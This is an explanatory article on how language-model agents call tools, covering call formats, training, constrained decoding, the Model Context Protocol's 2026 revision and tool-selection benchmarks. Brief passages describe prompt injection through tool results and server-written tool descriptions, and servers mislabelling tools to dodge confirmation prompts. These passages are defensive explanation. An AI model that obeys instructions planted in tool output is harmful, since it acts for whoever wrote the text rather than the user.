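# Tool calling in language model agents, and how functions and credentials widen what an agent can do

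## What is a tool call, and how does a model produce one?

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a language model take actions beyond writing text, such as looking up a record, running a program or sending a message. The model writes a request in a fixed format. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the function it names and returns the result to the model. Coding assistants, browsing assistants and most other products sold as "AI agents" work this way. What such a product can do depends on the model's skill, the functions the program offers and the credentials the program holds for other services.

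A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol, and each one has a number in the model's vocabulary. Mistral's documentation page *Tool Calling* gives a simplified example in which "Hello, how are" becomes the numbers 432, 523 and 87, and the model predicts 75, which stands for "you". Software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The context window is all the text the model can take into account when it predicts the next token. The model keeps no other memory of a conversation, so a chat program sends the earlier messages again with every new one.

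The host program is the software that runs the model, executes its tool calls and returns the results. Engineers also call it a harness or a scaffold. A tool is a function that the host program lets the model request, and an agent is a model and its host program working together towards a goal in a loop of calls and results. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), expresses this as an equation: agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where LLM is short for large language model. A model can do very little alone. Together AI, a company that sells access to models, notes that a model by itself has no internet connection, shell, file system or means of running code.

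### One question, from definition to answer

Suppose that on Wednesday 7 October 2026 somebody types "What is on my calendar on Friday?" into an assistant. The assistant's developer has written a function, `list_events`, that queries a calendar service, and has presented it to the model in a tool definition:

```json
{
  "name": "list_events",
  "description": "Lists the events in the user's calendar on one day, with start time and title. Use it for questions about the user's schedule. It does not change the calendar.",
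  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The day, written YYYY-MM-DD"
      }
    },
    "required": ["date"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a common text format for data with named fields. The last part is a schema, which lists the fields a call may contain and the type of value each one takes. Here a call must include the field `date` and may include no others. OpenAI's *Function calling* uses nearly this layout, and Anthropic's *Define tools* differs mainly in the name of the schema field. Developers can write definitions in their own code or get them from a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to host programs, most often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

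A model learns what a tool does mostly from its description. Anthropic rates detailed descriptions as by far the most important factor in how well a tool performs and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never receives the developer's code, only the schema and, later, the returned result. If `list_events` also mailed a copy of the calendar to a stranger, nothing in the model's context would show it.

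The host program sends the definition, the question and the current date to the service that runs the model. A model has no clock, so it needs the date to convert "Friday" into the year, month and day that the function takes. Qwen's *Function Calling*, a guide to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, puts the date in the user's message. The service then merges everything into one long text. OpenAI puts the definitions into the system message, the instructions that come before a conversation, in a syntax it has trained the model on. The definitions take up room in the context window, and the developer pays for them as input. Anthropic's version, which it publishes in outline, starts with a sentence stating that tools are available, followed by formatting instructions, the definitions, and then the developer's own system prompt and the tool settings.

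Now the model continues the text. For a model with suitable training, the likeliest continuation is a tool call:

```json
{"name": "list_events", "arguments": {"date": "2026-10-09"}}
```

At this point, the model has only written a line of text and stopped. No program has contacted a calendar yet. The service passes that line to the host program, along with an identifier for the call and the reason the model stopped, which is `tool_use` in Anthropic's interface.

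The host program parses the line. A careful one checks that it really offers a tool called `list_events` and that the arguments fit the schema, and then applies whatever rules the developer has set. It is free to refuse. "A tool request is not authorization," as Together AI puts it, and for sending money or deleting data the company advises developers to require a person's confirmation before the function runs. Reading a calendar hardly calls for that, so the host program runs `list_events`, which presents the calendar service with a credential: a key, token or password that makes a service accept a request. Back comes the tool result:

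```json
[{"start": "10:00", "title": "Dentist"}, {"start": "15:30", "title": "Call with Anna"}]
```

The host program adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again on the tool definitions, the question, the call and the result. This time the most likely continuation is a sentence for the user, such as "On Friday you have a dentist's appointment at ten and a call with Anna at half past three." The output contains no further call, so the host program shows the sentence and the loop ends.

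Lambert, in *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of his textbook on the later stages of model training, gives the loop as a few lines of code. In simplified form:

```
conversation = [question]
repeat:
    reply = model(conversation, tool_definitions)
    add reply to conversation
    if reply contains no tool call: show reply and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run(call)
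        add result to conversation
```

Longer tasks take more rounds of tool calls. In Together AI's example, a coding agent fixing a failing test reads two files, runs the test, edits one of the files, runs the test again, and then writes its summary. Each round adds to the conversation. Because a model can get stuck repeating near-identical calls, Together AI advises capping the number of rounds and considers a limit of 20 to 50 reasonable for most tasks.

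Only the line `run(call)` interacts with the outside world, and it is part of the host program. The model's only information about what happened is the result that the host program writes. For instance, the two sample functions in Qwen's guide return fixed numbers, 26.1 and 25.9 degrees, for any city and any day. The model reports these as the weather in San Francisco and predicts a slight drop tomorrow.

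Anthropic offers versions of web search, page fetching and code execution that run on its own servers instead of the developer's computer. Those servers then do part of the host program's job. A single request from the developer may trigger several searches, up to a limit on the number of rounds, before an answer comes back. The model still doesn't run the functions itself, but the developer's software receives the calls only after Anthropic has executed them, so it can't check each one first.

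### How a call stands out from ordinary text

The model processes the tool definition, the question, the call and the result as one continuous sequence of tokens. The programmer Armin Ronacher, in *Better Models* (2026), calls this "rather crude in-band signalling", meaning that commands travel in the same stream as content, so the stream needs a marker to show where a call begins.

Most current models do this with control tokens, which are extra vocabulary entries that stand for boundaries rather than words. A chat template, a small script that accompanies an openly published model, inserts these tokens when it turns a list of messages and tool definitions into the single sequence the model expects. In the widely used software library that Hugging Face's *Tool use* documents, the developer passes the tools to the template as JSON schemas or ordinary Python functions.

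Mistral documents the full sequence for several of its tokenizers (the programs that turn text into tokens). Its example gives the model one tool, a calculator, and the question "What's 2+2?" The sequence opens with a start-of-text token, followed by the calculator's JSON definition between two tokens that mark the start and end of the tool list. The user's question comes next, between its own opening and closing markers, and ends the prompt. The model then writes a control token that means "tool calls follow", the JSON for a call to `calculator` with the argument `2+2`, and an end token. The host program runs the calculation and appends the result, 4, between two more control tokens. The model then writes "2+2=4".

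Parsing is simple under such a scheme. The host program, or the server software beneath it, looks for the "tool calls follow" token. If the token is present, everything from there to the end token should be JSON, which any standard JSON library can read; otherwise, the output is a message for the user. Mistral also presents control tokens as a security measure, saying that users can never inject them. If the software encodes user text as plain text, typing the marker's characters into a chat box produces ordinary tokens instead of the control token. This protects only the boundaries and does not prevent prompt injection, where a model treats a sentence inside a tool result as an instruction.

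A later version of Mistral's format gives every call a short random identifier and repeats it in the result, so that each result can be matched to its call. Another version changes little except the spaces after the control tokens. Such small details can matter because the model has learned one exact format. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, written for companies that run its open models on their own servers, warns that a prompt in the wrong format will at least make function calling worse.

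Each family of models has its own conventions for writing tool calls. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models divide their output into channels, and OpenAI states that calls to a developer's functions normally go on the one named "commentary". Anthropic's template has the model write something that resembles XML, a notation that uses tags like those in web pages. It warns that the output may not be valid XML and that the service extracts the calls by pattern matching. Software that serves many models therefore needs many parsers. llama.cpp, a program that runs open models on ordinary computers, has dedicated handlers for some families and uses a generic format for the rest, which may take more tokens, according to its *Function Calling* documentation.

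Sometimes the text does not parse. Qwen's guide says that a model will not always follow the protocol, even with the proper template, and advises developers to have a remedy ready. Usually, the host program returns an error message in place of a result, and the model reads it in the next round and writes a corrected call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a field for marking such a result as an error.

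### How models learn to call tools

A model trained only to predict internet text might follow a question about Friday with another question or an imaginary calendar as easily as with a tool call. Lambert treats tool use as a skill that a model needs training to learn.

The field usually traces current practice to two papers. ReAct, by Yao and colleagues (2022), arranged a model's output as a repeating pattern of thought, action and observation, so that each result could change the plan before the next step. Toolformer, by Schick and colleagues (2023), trained a model to decide which functions to call, when, and with what arguments, using examples the model had labelled itself. Its tools included a calculator, a translation system and a calendar. Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. Every current agent still alternates between reasoning and acting, but Qwen's guide recommends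 against ReAct-style templates for reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. Those templates rely on certain trigger words to identify a call, and a reasoning model may write those words while it is still thinking.

Training today starts with supervised examples. Each one is a complete conversation of the kind described above, with tool definitions, a question, a correct call, a result and an answer. People are an expensive source of such conversations, so developers generate most of them with other models or with the model itself, Lambert reports. Training then adjusts the model so that the next token in each example becomes more probable, with one exception. The trainer usually leaves out the tokens of the tool results:

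$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to token $x_t$ given all the tokens before it. The factor $m_t$ is 1 where the model should learn to write the token, as in a call or an answer, and 0 where the token came from a tool. Training lowers $L$. Without the zeros, training would also teach the model to write calendar entries itself, when the host program should supply them.

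Supervised examples are often enough to teach the format and a sensible choice of tool. Developers can then train the model on pairs of better and worse conversations, which Lambert finds useful for teaching it when to call a tool and when to answer directly. For tasks that take many steps, developers use reinforcement learning. The model works in a practice environment and produces a trajectory $a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T$, where each $a_t$ is the model's output and each $o_t$ is what the environment returned. A checker grades the finished attempt with a single reward, $r_T$, and training makes the outputs of successful attempts more likely. For example, if the task were to move Friday's dentist appointment to Monday, the checker might inspect the calendar afterwards.

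So the reward doesn't cover how a model reached its result unless somebody builds a test for that. Ronacher found what may be a side effect of this in Pi, an open coding agent whose edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. In July 2026, two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, were adding fields that the schema does not contain, such as `requireUnique`, `in_file` and `cost`. The older Claude models did not do this. In the failed calls he inspected, the replacement texts were correct to the byte.

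Ronacher suspects that the fault comes from the training environment. His reading of the compressed source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggests that it silently discards unknown fields and repairs other small errors. If Anthropic trains its models in Claude Code or something like it, a slightly malformed call would still complete the task and earn the reward, so training would not discourage the error. The hypothesis is plausible, and it fits Anthropic's account of the tool schemas it publishes for running commands and editing files. Anthropic says it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories with those exact schemas, and that Claude calls them more reliably than a custom tool for the same purpose. But nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the training. The evidence for the fault is also thin, because Ronacher could not reproduce it with a fresh prompt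 and his failure rate of about 20% comes from continuing one user's session. Anthropic has since released newer models.

### Optional, forced and parallel calls

By default, the model can either call a tool or reply directly. OpenAI and Anthropic both name this setting `auto`. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude then calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the context. It replies directly to conversational remarks and questions about facts that rarely change. The developer can use instructions in the system prompt to change when the model calls a tool.

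Instead of leaving the choice to the model, a developer can also use a setting that forbids tool calls, requires a call to some tool, or requires a call to a particular tool. OpenAI also lets developers limit calls to a subset of the defined tools while leaving the other definitions in the prompt, so the prompt can describe tools the model can't currently call.

Anthropic's interface forces a tool call by writing the beginning of the reply itself, so the model starts partway through the call and can only complete it. The model therefore can't write an explanation or visible reasoning first, and it can't decline to make the call. If the calendar assistant forced `list_events` on every message, a user who typed "thanks" would trigger a query for an arbitrary date. Anthropic has dropped the feature from its newest models. A request that forces a call on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 returns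 an error, and the company recommends `auto` together with the strict mode described below.

One reply may contain several calls. A question about Friday and Saturday would probably produce two calls to `list_events`, and the host program would match the results to the calls by their identifiers. This saves a round trip and is harmless when the calls only read data. But the model writes all the calls in a batch before it sees any results. Suppose the user wants a dentist appointment moved to Monday, and the model writes a deletion and a new booking together. If the booking fails because Monday is full, the host program may already have deleted the original appointment. Together AI lists making parallel calls when the task needs sequential ones as one of the five common failures in tool use. OpenAI lets developers turn parallel calls off, and llama.cpp leaves them off by default.

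### What constrained decoding guarantees

Checking a call after the model has written it is one way to deal with malformed text. The other is to make malformed text impossible. Constrained decoding does this at the point where the software picks the next token. The software keeps track of the position in the schema and works out which tokens could legally come next. It gives all the others a probability of zero and picks from what remains. If $A_t$ is the set of legal tokens at step $t$, the new probability of a token $v$ in $A_t$ is

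$$p'(v) = \frac{p_\theta(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_{u \in A_t} p_\theta(u \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

and it is zero for every token outside $A_t$.

Pi's edit tool is an example of this mechanism. Ronacher noticed that the invented fields appeared just after the model had closed the long replacement text, where it could write either a closing brace to end the entry or a comma to start another field. The schema allows no further field there, so constrained decoding gives the comma probability zero and leaves only the brace. When he turned on strict mode, the setting that guarantees that a call matches its schema, the errors disappeared from his runs. Anthropic does not publish the internals, and he infers the mechanism from this effect. OpenAI recommends that developers always use strict mode. Its drawbacks are that the schema must list every field as required, some features of JSON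 Schema are unavailable, and, Ronacher reports, Anthropic's service rejects tool definitions that are too complex.

The guarantee covers the form of the call. Suppose the calendar assistant also has a `delete_events` tool with the same schema as `list_events`, and the user is still asking what is scheduled for Friday 9 October.

| Tool in the call | Argument | Fits the schema? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
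| `list_events` | `date`: 2026-10-09 | Yes | The right answer |
| `list_events` | `day`: 2026-10-09 | No | Constrained decoding rules this call out |
| `list_events` | `date`: Friday | Yes, any string does | The function cannot read the date and returns an error |
| `list_events` | `date`: 2026-10-16 | Yes | A confident answer about the wrong Friday |
| `delete_events` | `date`: 2026-10-09 | Yes | Friday's appointments vanish |

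Of the four errors, constrained decoding prevents only the one in the second row. That error was also the least dangerous, because a host program that validates its input would have caught it anyway, whereas the last two would pass validation.

A tighter schema helps up to a point. The developer could replace "any string" with a date pattern, which would deal with the third row, but patterns can still accept invalid values. A sample timestamp pattern in OpenAI's documentation allows any one or two digits as the day of the month, so 99 February would pass. OpenAI also warns that an elaborate grammar can push a model to produce text unlike its usual output, and the result can be long, repetitive, and syntactically valid but wrong in meaning.

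A required field can cause a model to make up a value. Suppose a user asks, "What's on my calendar the day Anna visits?" and nothing in the conversation gives the day. The model should ask which day it is. But once it has begun a call to `list_events`, the schema requires a date, and constrained decoding will force the model to produce one even if it has no basis for it. In OpenAI's strict mode, developers can work around this by allowing the field to be `null`, but the function must then handle a missing date sensibly.

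OpenAI also recommends that the model not fill in arguments the host program already knows. In its example, a customer has already picked an order from a menu, so the refund function should take no order number from the model, and the developer's code should supply it instead. This prevents the model from specifying someone else's order.

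## How do servers add tools to an agent?

The developer of the calendar assistant wrote `list_events` by hand, for one assistant and one calendar service. To connect a rival assistant to the same service, its developer has to write another connector. If M applications each need N services, that makes M × N connectors, or 500 for ten assistants and fifty services. With a shared protocol, each application implements the protocol once and each service gets one server that follows it, so any application can connect to any service. This takes M + N pieces of software, or 60 in the same example.

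Servers usually add tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released it in November 2024 and handed it over a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so that no single vendor would control it. In July 2026, the project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though downloads overstate use because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts more than 950 servers in Claude's directory.

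M + N is correct only if client and server developers interpret the specification the same way. They interpreted it differently on how long a server should keep information about a client, and the project has since removed that part of the protocol.

### Hosts, clients and servers

In MCP, the host program acts as the host and contains one or more clients, which exchange messages with servers. The model never contacts a server itself. The Model Context Protocol architecture makes the host responsible for deciding which connections to allow and for obtaining the user's consent. Besides tools, a server can offer resources, such as files for the host to read, and prompts, which are templates.

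Suppose the calendar company publishes a server. The host's client first sends it a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. They look almost the same as the definition the assistant's developer wrote, so the host program can present them to the model in the usual layout. When the user asks about Friday and the model writes its call to `list_events`, the client sends this:

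```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Name: list_events
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "list_events",
   "arguments": {"date": "2026-10-09"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "calendar-assistant", "version": "1.0"}}}}
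```

The body follows JSON-RPC, a common format for asking another program to run a function. The model supplied only the tool's name and the date, and the client added everything else. Under `_meta`, the protocol version and the client's capabilities are compulsory, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, and the client should also identify itself. The empty braces mean that this client supports no optional features. (The sample request in the release announcement leaves out both compulsory fields, so it is a poor one to copy.)

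The request's headers repeat the method and tool name from its body. A gateway, the checkpoint through which many companies route their network traffic, can then block or forward a call without reading the body. The server must reject a request whose headers and body don't match, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. Otherwise, a gateway might approve `list_events` while the server runs `delete_events`.

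The server's response is shorter:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "10:00 Dentist, 15:30 Call with Anna"}],
   "isError": false}}
```

A server may also send the same output as structured data, but its developer can't currently know which version a given host will show the model. The project's roadmap lists this as a problem to fix.

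*Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers these messages, distinguishes two kinds of failure. A request for an unknown tool produces a protocol error, which the model can rarely do much about. A date in the wrong format produces an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, which the host should pass on to the model.

### What changed in July 2026

The previous version, from November 2025, required a client to begin with a handshake in which both sides stated their protocol version and optional features. The server could then issue a session number, which the client repeated with every later request. Vaswani (2026) notes in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that only the handshake was mandatory. Sessions were awkward for large services, which run many copies of a server and spread requests among them. Either each client had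 to keep returning to the copy that issued its session number, or all the copies had to share a store of sessions.

Worse, nobody had defined what a session was. According to *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that abolished sessions, ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and Claude's web version did the same until recently. Most desktop applications kept one session from launch until the user quit, while web applications typically opened one for each page load. A shop's server that tied a basket to the session would therefore lose the basket between two calls from ChatGPT, and in a desktop application it would put purchases from separate conversations into one basket. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that two conversations could also share state through one server, with instructions from one influencing the other.

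The version of 28 July 2026 has no handshake or sessions. Each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, as in the example above, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can send an optional `server/discover` request to learn a server's features in advance.

Clients can now cache a server's tool list and reuse it. Previously, the list could differ between sessions, so a client had to fetch it again each time to be sure it was correct. This led to many requests when an agent started subagents, which are helper agents that each take on part of a task. Twenty subagents that each used ten servers made 200 list requests, and now ten are enough. The response includes `ttlMs`, the list's lifetime in milliseconds, and `cacheScope`, which determines whether different users may share the cached copy. The specification's example uses a lifetime of five minutes.

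Caching the tool list is safe only if the list does not depend on earlier events in the connection, and the new version forbids such dependence. Alexander gives the example of a database server that at first listed only `connect_database`, then added `query` and `list_tables` once the model had called it. Such a server must now list all three tools from the start. This also makes servers easier to review, because calls can no longer unlock more tools. The list may still depend on the credential sent with the request, and it may change when the operator releases a new version of the server, so a review covers only the list as it stood at the time.

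The revision also changed how a server gets input from the user in the middle of a call. Earlier, the server sent its question over a connection that both sides had to hold open. Now it returns a result of type `input_required`, containing the question and a block of text that records its progress. The client asks the user, then resends the original call with the answer and that text attached. A call to `delete_events` might first return "Delete 2 events on 9 October?" and delete them only on the second attempt. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project and to confirm queries that would delete data. The model doesn't have to write the answer, so the confirmation relies on the server's developer to build it in and on the host to ask a person, rather than on the model's judgement.

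A server may send such questions only while it is working on a request from the client. The Model Context Protocol project introduced this rule so that users don't receive prompts unexpectedly. For similar reasons, the project has deprecated sampling, which let a server have the host's model write text for it. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, writes that sampling blurred the trust boundaries between server and host. Sampling will keep working for at least a year.

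Removing sessions breaks some existing servers, though probably not many. Alexander's proposal includes a survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers. It found that the application did not use the session number in 90% of them, and that only 2.5% stored application data under it. These results may not hold for large commercial servers, whose code is not public. Servers can stay on the old version for now, and a client that supports both versions will use whichever one the server supports. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release plan.

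### Handles

A server that has to remember something between calls now does so with a handle, an identifier that it returns to the model and expects back as an argument. With the shop from the specification's example, buying a pair of shoes takes three calls:

```
create_basket()                                → Created basket bsk_a1b2c3
add_item(basket_id="bsk_a1b2c3", sku="shoes")  → Added shoes to bsk_a1b2c3 (1 item)
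checkout(basket_id="bsk_a1b2c3")
```

The server stores the contents under `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model copies that string from the first result into the later calls. The protocol treats the string like any other text. Many servers already worked this way for lasting objects. GitHub's server returns a number when it creates a pull request (a proposed change to a program), and its tools for reading, updating and merging the pull request take that number.

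Handles let agents share some state while keeping other state separate, which sessions could not do. In Alexander's example, a main agent sends several subagents to research products for a single order. They need a common basket, but each needs its own browser so that one doesn't leave a page another is still reading. With sessions, the subagents would have to share both the basket and the browser, or neither. With handles, the main agent calls `create_basket` once and gives its handle to all the subagents, and each one then calls `create_browser` for itself.

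Because the handle is part of the conversation's text, it also survives a restart, and a user can paste it into another conversation or give it to a colleague. The model can also use it with other servers. For example, it could take a pull request number from GitHub's server and include it in a message sent through a chat server, although neither company has built anything to connect the two services. The connection exists only in the model's context, and the model can connect any tools this way if the results of one fit the arguments of another.

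This makes the model responsible for keeping track of identifiers. It may write one slightly wrong, or lose one when the host program summarises a long conversation. If it loses a basket's identifier, the basket still exists but the model can no longer refer to it. Alexander believes that current models carry identifiers reliably, but he argues from everyday cases such as file paths and web addresses and cites no measurements. The protocol also doesn't mark which strings are handles, so a host can't automatically pick out the ones that a summary must keep.

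Handles also end up in chat logs and in the instructions to subagents, where other people may see them. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore advises servers to treat a handle as a name, and to check on every call whether the caller's credential allows access to the thing the handle names. A server without a login can't check this, so anybody who has the handle can use the basket. On such a server, the handle should be long, random and short-lived.

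### Local and remote servers

Jaiswal writes that MCP began as a way for a single desktop application to communicate with a program on the same computer. Many servers still run this way. The host program starts the local server and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that every program has. Users can install some of these servers with one click from a bundle file that contains everything the server needs.

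A local server normally runs under the user's own account. Unless something confines it, its code can open any file the user can open and read any key in its environment. The tool list limits only what the model can request, so a local weather server with the single tool `get_weather` could still read the user's documents.

A remote server runs on somebody else's computers, and the host contacts it over the internet. The server receives the arguments and the credential that the host sends, but it has no direct access to the user's disk. Its operator can change the code or the tool descriptions at any time without changing anything on the user's machine. A local server stays the same until somebody updates it, although some people set theirs to download the newest version at every start.

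"Local" describes only where the server runs. A local calendar server still sends the date and the user's key to the company that stores the calendar. Local servers also have a version of the session problem. Some keep a single browser open for as long as they run, which could be one conversation or everything the user does in a day, depending on the host. Alexander recommends handles for these servers too.

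### What comes with a connection

The developer of the calendar assistant chose to offer one function, which reads the calendar. The calendar company's server has many kinds of customers, so its list of tools might also include `create_event`, `delete_events` and `share_calendar`. If the host program passes the whole list to the model, the agent can delete appointments even when the user only wants to ask about Friday.

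Either the server or the host program can prevent this. The server can return only the tools that the credential's scope permits, so a read-only credential would produce a shorter list. The host can leave tool definitions out of the model's context and refuse calls to those tools. The specification doesn't require either measure. It recommends that applications show users which tools the model has, indicate when one runs and ask for confirmation, but a host that does none of this can still comply with the protocol.

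Filtering by hand takes work. Tool definitions may include annotations that could help automate it, for example by marking a tool as read-only or destructive, but these come from the server. A host must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server, because a server could mark every tool as read-only to avoid confirmation prompts. If two servers each offer a tool called `search`, the host also needs a way to tell them apart, such as a prefix. It can't safely use the name a server gives itself, since another server may have the same one.

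Long lists of tools also take up context and make it harder for the model to choose well. In August 2026, the Model Context Protocol project announced work on "progressive discovery", in which a server would first offer a small entry point and reveal more of its tools as the conversation narrows. This would save space, and it would also mean that the model can reach more tools than are in its context at the start of a conversation.

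The other consequence is that, with a server, the calendar company rather than the assistant's developer writes what the model reads about the tools, such as the description of `list_events`. This text goes into the context and shapes how the model uses the tools. A server can also supply general instructions, which the Model Context Protocol project likens to a user manual for the model. The wording of results and error messages comes from the server too.

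Most of the text in tool descriptions is useful. A shop should state in the description of `create_basket` that baskets expire after 24 hours, because the model has no other way to find out. But a description can also contain a sales pitch, an outdated claim or a prompt injection. The host program can't check it against a remote server's code, because it receives only the description. The server may also send a different description the next time the host refreshes the list of tools.

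### Functions, servers and skills

A developer with one application and one calendar gains little from MCP, since they need one connector either way. Defining the function directly is simpler, and the developer controls its wording, its schema and the code that runs. They can then easily keep certain arguments away from the model, such as the order number in OpenAI's refund example. With a server, somebody else designs the schema. A draft MCP extension for files would give back some of this control. The server would mark an argument as a file, the host's client would fill it in, and a large file would go straight to storage without passing through the model's context.

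Skills are another way to extend an agent. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. The host program at first shows the model only the skill's name and a short description, and the model reads the rest when a task needs it. For example, the Model Context Protocol documentation has a guide to using skills that lead a coding assistant through designing and building a server.

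| | Directly defined function | MCP server | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual author | The application's developer | Often a third party | Anyone who can write instructions |
| What it adds | One tool | Every tool on its list, unless the host filters | Instructions, sometimes scripts |
| In the context from the start | The definition | All the definitions, unless the host filters or delays them | A name and a short description |
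| Where its code runs | In the developer's software | In a separate program, local or remote | Through tools the agent already has |

The last row matters most for what an agent can do. A skill's script runs only if the agent already has a tool for running programs, and it runs with that tool's access. If an agent has a command line and a key to the user's calendar, a skill with a script for deleting old appointments adds no tool or credential. The agent could have written the same script itself, but the skill makes it much more likely to run one.

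## Does an agent with more tools perform better?

Adding a tool to an agent can make new tasks possible, but it also gives the model one more definition to read and one more option to rule out on every other task. A calendar assistant that has only `list_events` needs `create_event` and `delete_events` to move a dentist appointment. Once it has them, the model has to choose among three tools even when the user only asks what is scheduled for Friday.

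A simple formula keeps the two effects apart:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(A)\cdot P(S \mid A)$$

Here $A$ means that the model has every tool the task needs, and $S$ means that it then completes the task. The formula assumes that a task fails if a necessary tool is missing. Extra tools raise $P(A)$ or leave it unchanged, but they may lower $P(S \mid A)$ by an amount that depends heavily on the model. In a 2026 experiment, the strongest models lost almost no accuracy when the number of tools grew from 8 to 128, while two others lost more than 50 percentage points, mostly because of a limit on reply length.

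### What the definitions cost

The most predictable drawback of adding tools is that their definitions take up space in the context window. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of an agent connected to five MCP servers. GitHub's server has 35 tools, whose definitions take up about 26,000 tokens. The server for Slack, a workplace chat service, has only 11 tools, but their definitions take up 21,000 tokens. Three servers for monitoring software (Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) add 12 tools and 8,000 tokens. In total, the 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything.

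The number of tools is a poor guide to how much context their definitions use, since a Slack definition averages about 1,900 tokens and a GitHub definition about 740. A server for Jira, a task-tracking program, would add another 17,000 tokens. Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own work, about two thirds of a 200,000-token context window.

The model also processes the definitions again in every round of the loop. In the five-server example, that adds up to 550,000 tokens of definitions over ten rounds. Caching an unchanged prompt makes the repeats cheaper, but the definitions still occupy the context window.

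Tool definitions take up space in an agent's context window, and with enough tools they no longer fit. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3.8-27B on ten tasks, with every tool definition in the model's context. The model solved nine tasks both with 42 tools and with 200, but the tokens used per task rose from about 87,000 to 164,000. With 2,000 tools, the definitions overflowed the context window and the agent couldn't run. Ten tasks are too few to say much about accuracy, but the increase in token use is clear.

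### Errors of selection and of arguments

A model can pick the wrong tool, or pick the right one but give it the wrong arguments. Anthropic says these are the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) builds several kinds of wrong choice into a test set of 100 synthetic tools. Some tools are near-duplicates, like `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`. Others are relevant but wrong. If the user wants to change an existing appointment and the model calls `create_event`, the calendar ends up with two appointments. The model can also call the right tool too early. `update_event` needs the appointment's identifier, so the model has to look that up first. All these calls can fit their schemas, so constrained decoding doesn't prevent them.

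Similar tools seem to do more harm than a long list does by itself. *RS-Claw* (2026) describes tests with agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. When all the tool definitions were in the context, accuracy fell continuously as the experimenters added tools from the same field, up to a total of 104. Adding tools from unrelated fields did not produce the same continuous decline. This may explain why GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 performed about equally well with short and long lists in *ToolDreamer* (2025), up to the most tools they could take (128 and about 50, respectively). The extra tools in that test were chosen at random, so few of them would have resembled the right one.

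Errors in arguments often come from things a schema can't express. In Anthropic's example, the schema for a function that creates a support ticket doesn't show whether a user's identifier looks like `12345` or `USR-12345`, or which tickets need a contact person. Developers can add a few sample calls to the definition. This makes the definition longer, but in Anthropic's internal tests it raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

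### How agents fail with real tools

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that human experts wrote for 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. The requests never name a server or a tool. The agent gets 6 to 37 tools per task, 15 on average. About four are necessary, and the others are plausible distractors. A language model compares the agent's answer with a list of facts that a correct answer should contain, and the agent passes if its answer covers at least three quarters of them.

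Meta's Muse Spark scored highest at 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 78.2%. These differences are within the margin of error, and Anthropic and Google have since announced newer models.

Bandi and colleagues also ran an automated diagnosis of roughly 6,900 failures. The agent chose the wrong tool in 9.0% of them and gave malformed arguments in 6.9%. It called no tool in another 10.5% and failed to recover from an error in 10.3%. The remaining 63.3% had little to do with the mechanics of tool calls. These included stopping before the agent had enough evidence (18.7%), misunderstanding the task (15.1%) and combining correct results into a wrong answer (12.0%).

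Scores are lower in a benchmark that requires consistent success. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks drawn from 121 servers and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts. The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51.2% of the tasks by this standard and 58.9% in single attempts. The test did not include the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

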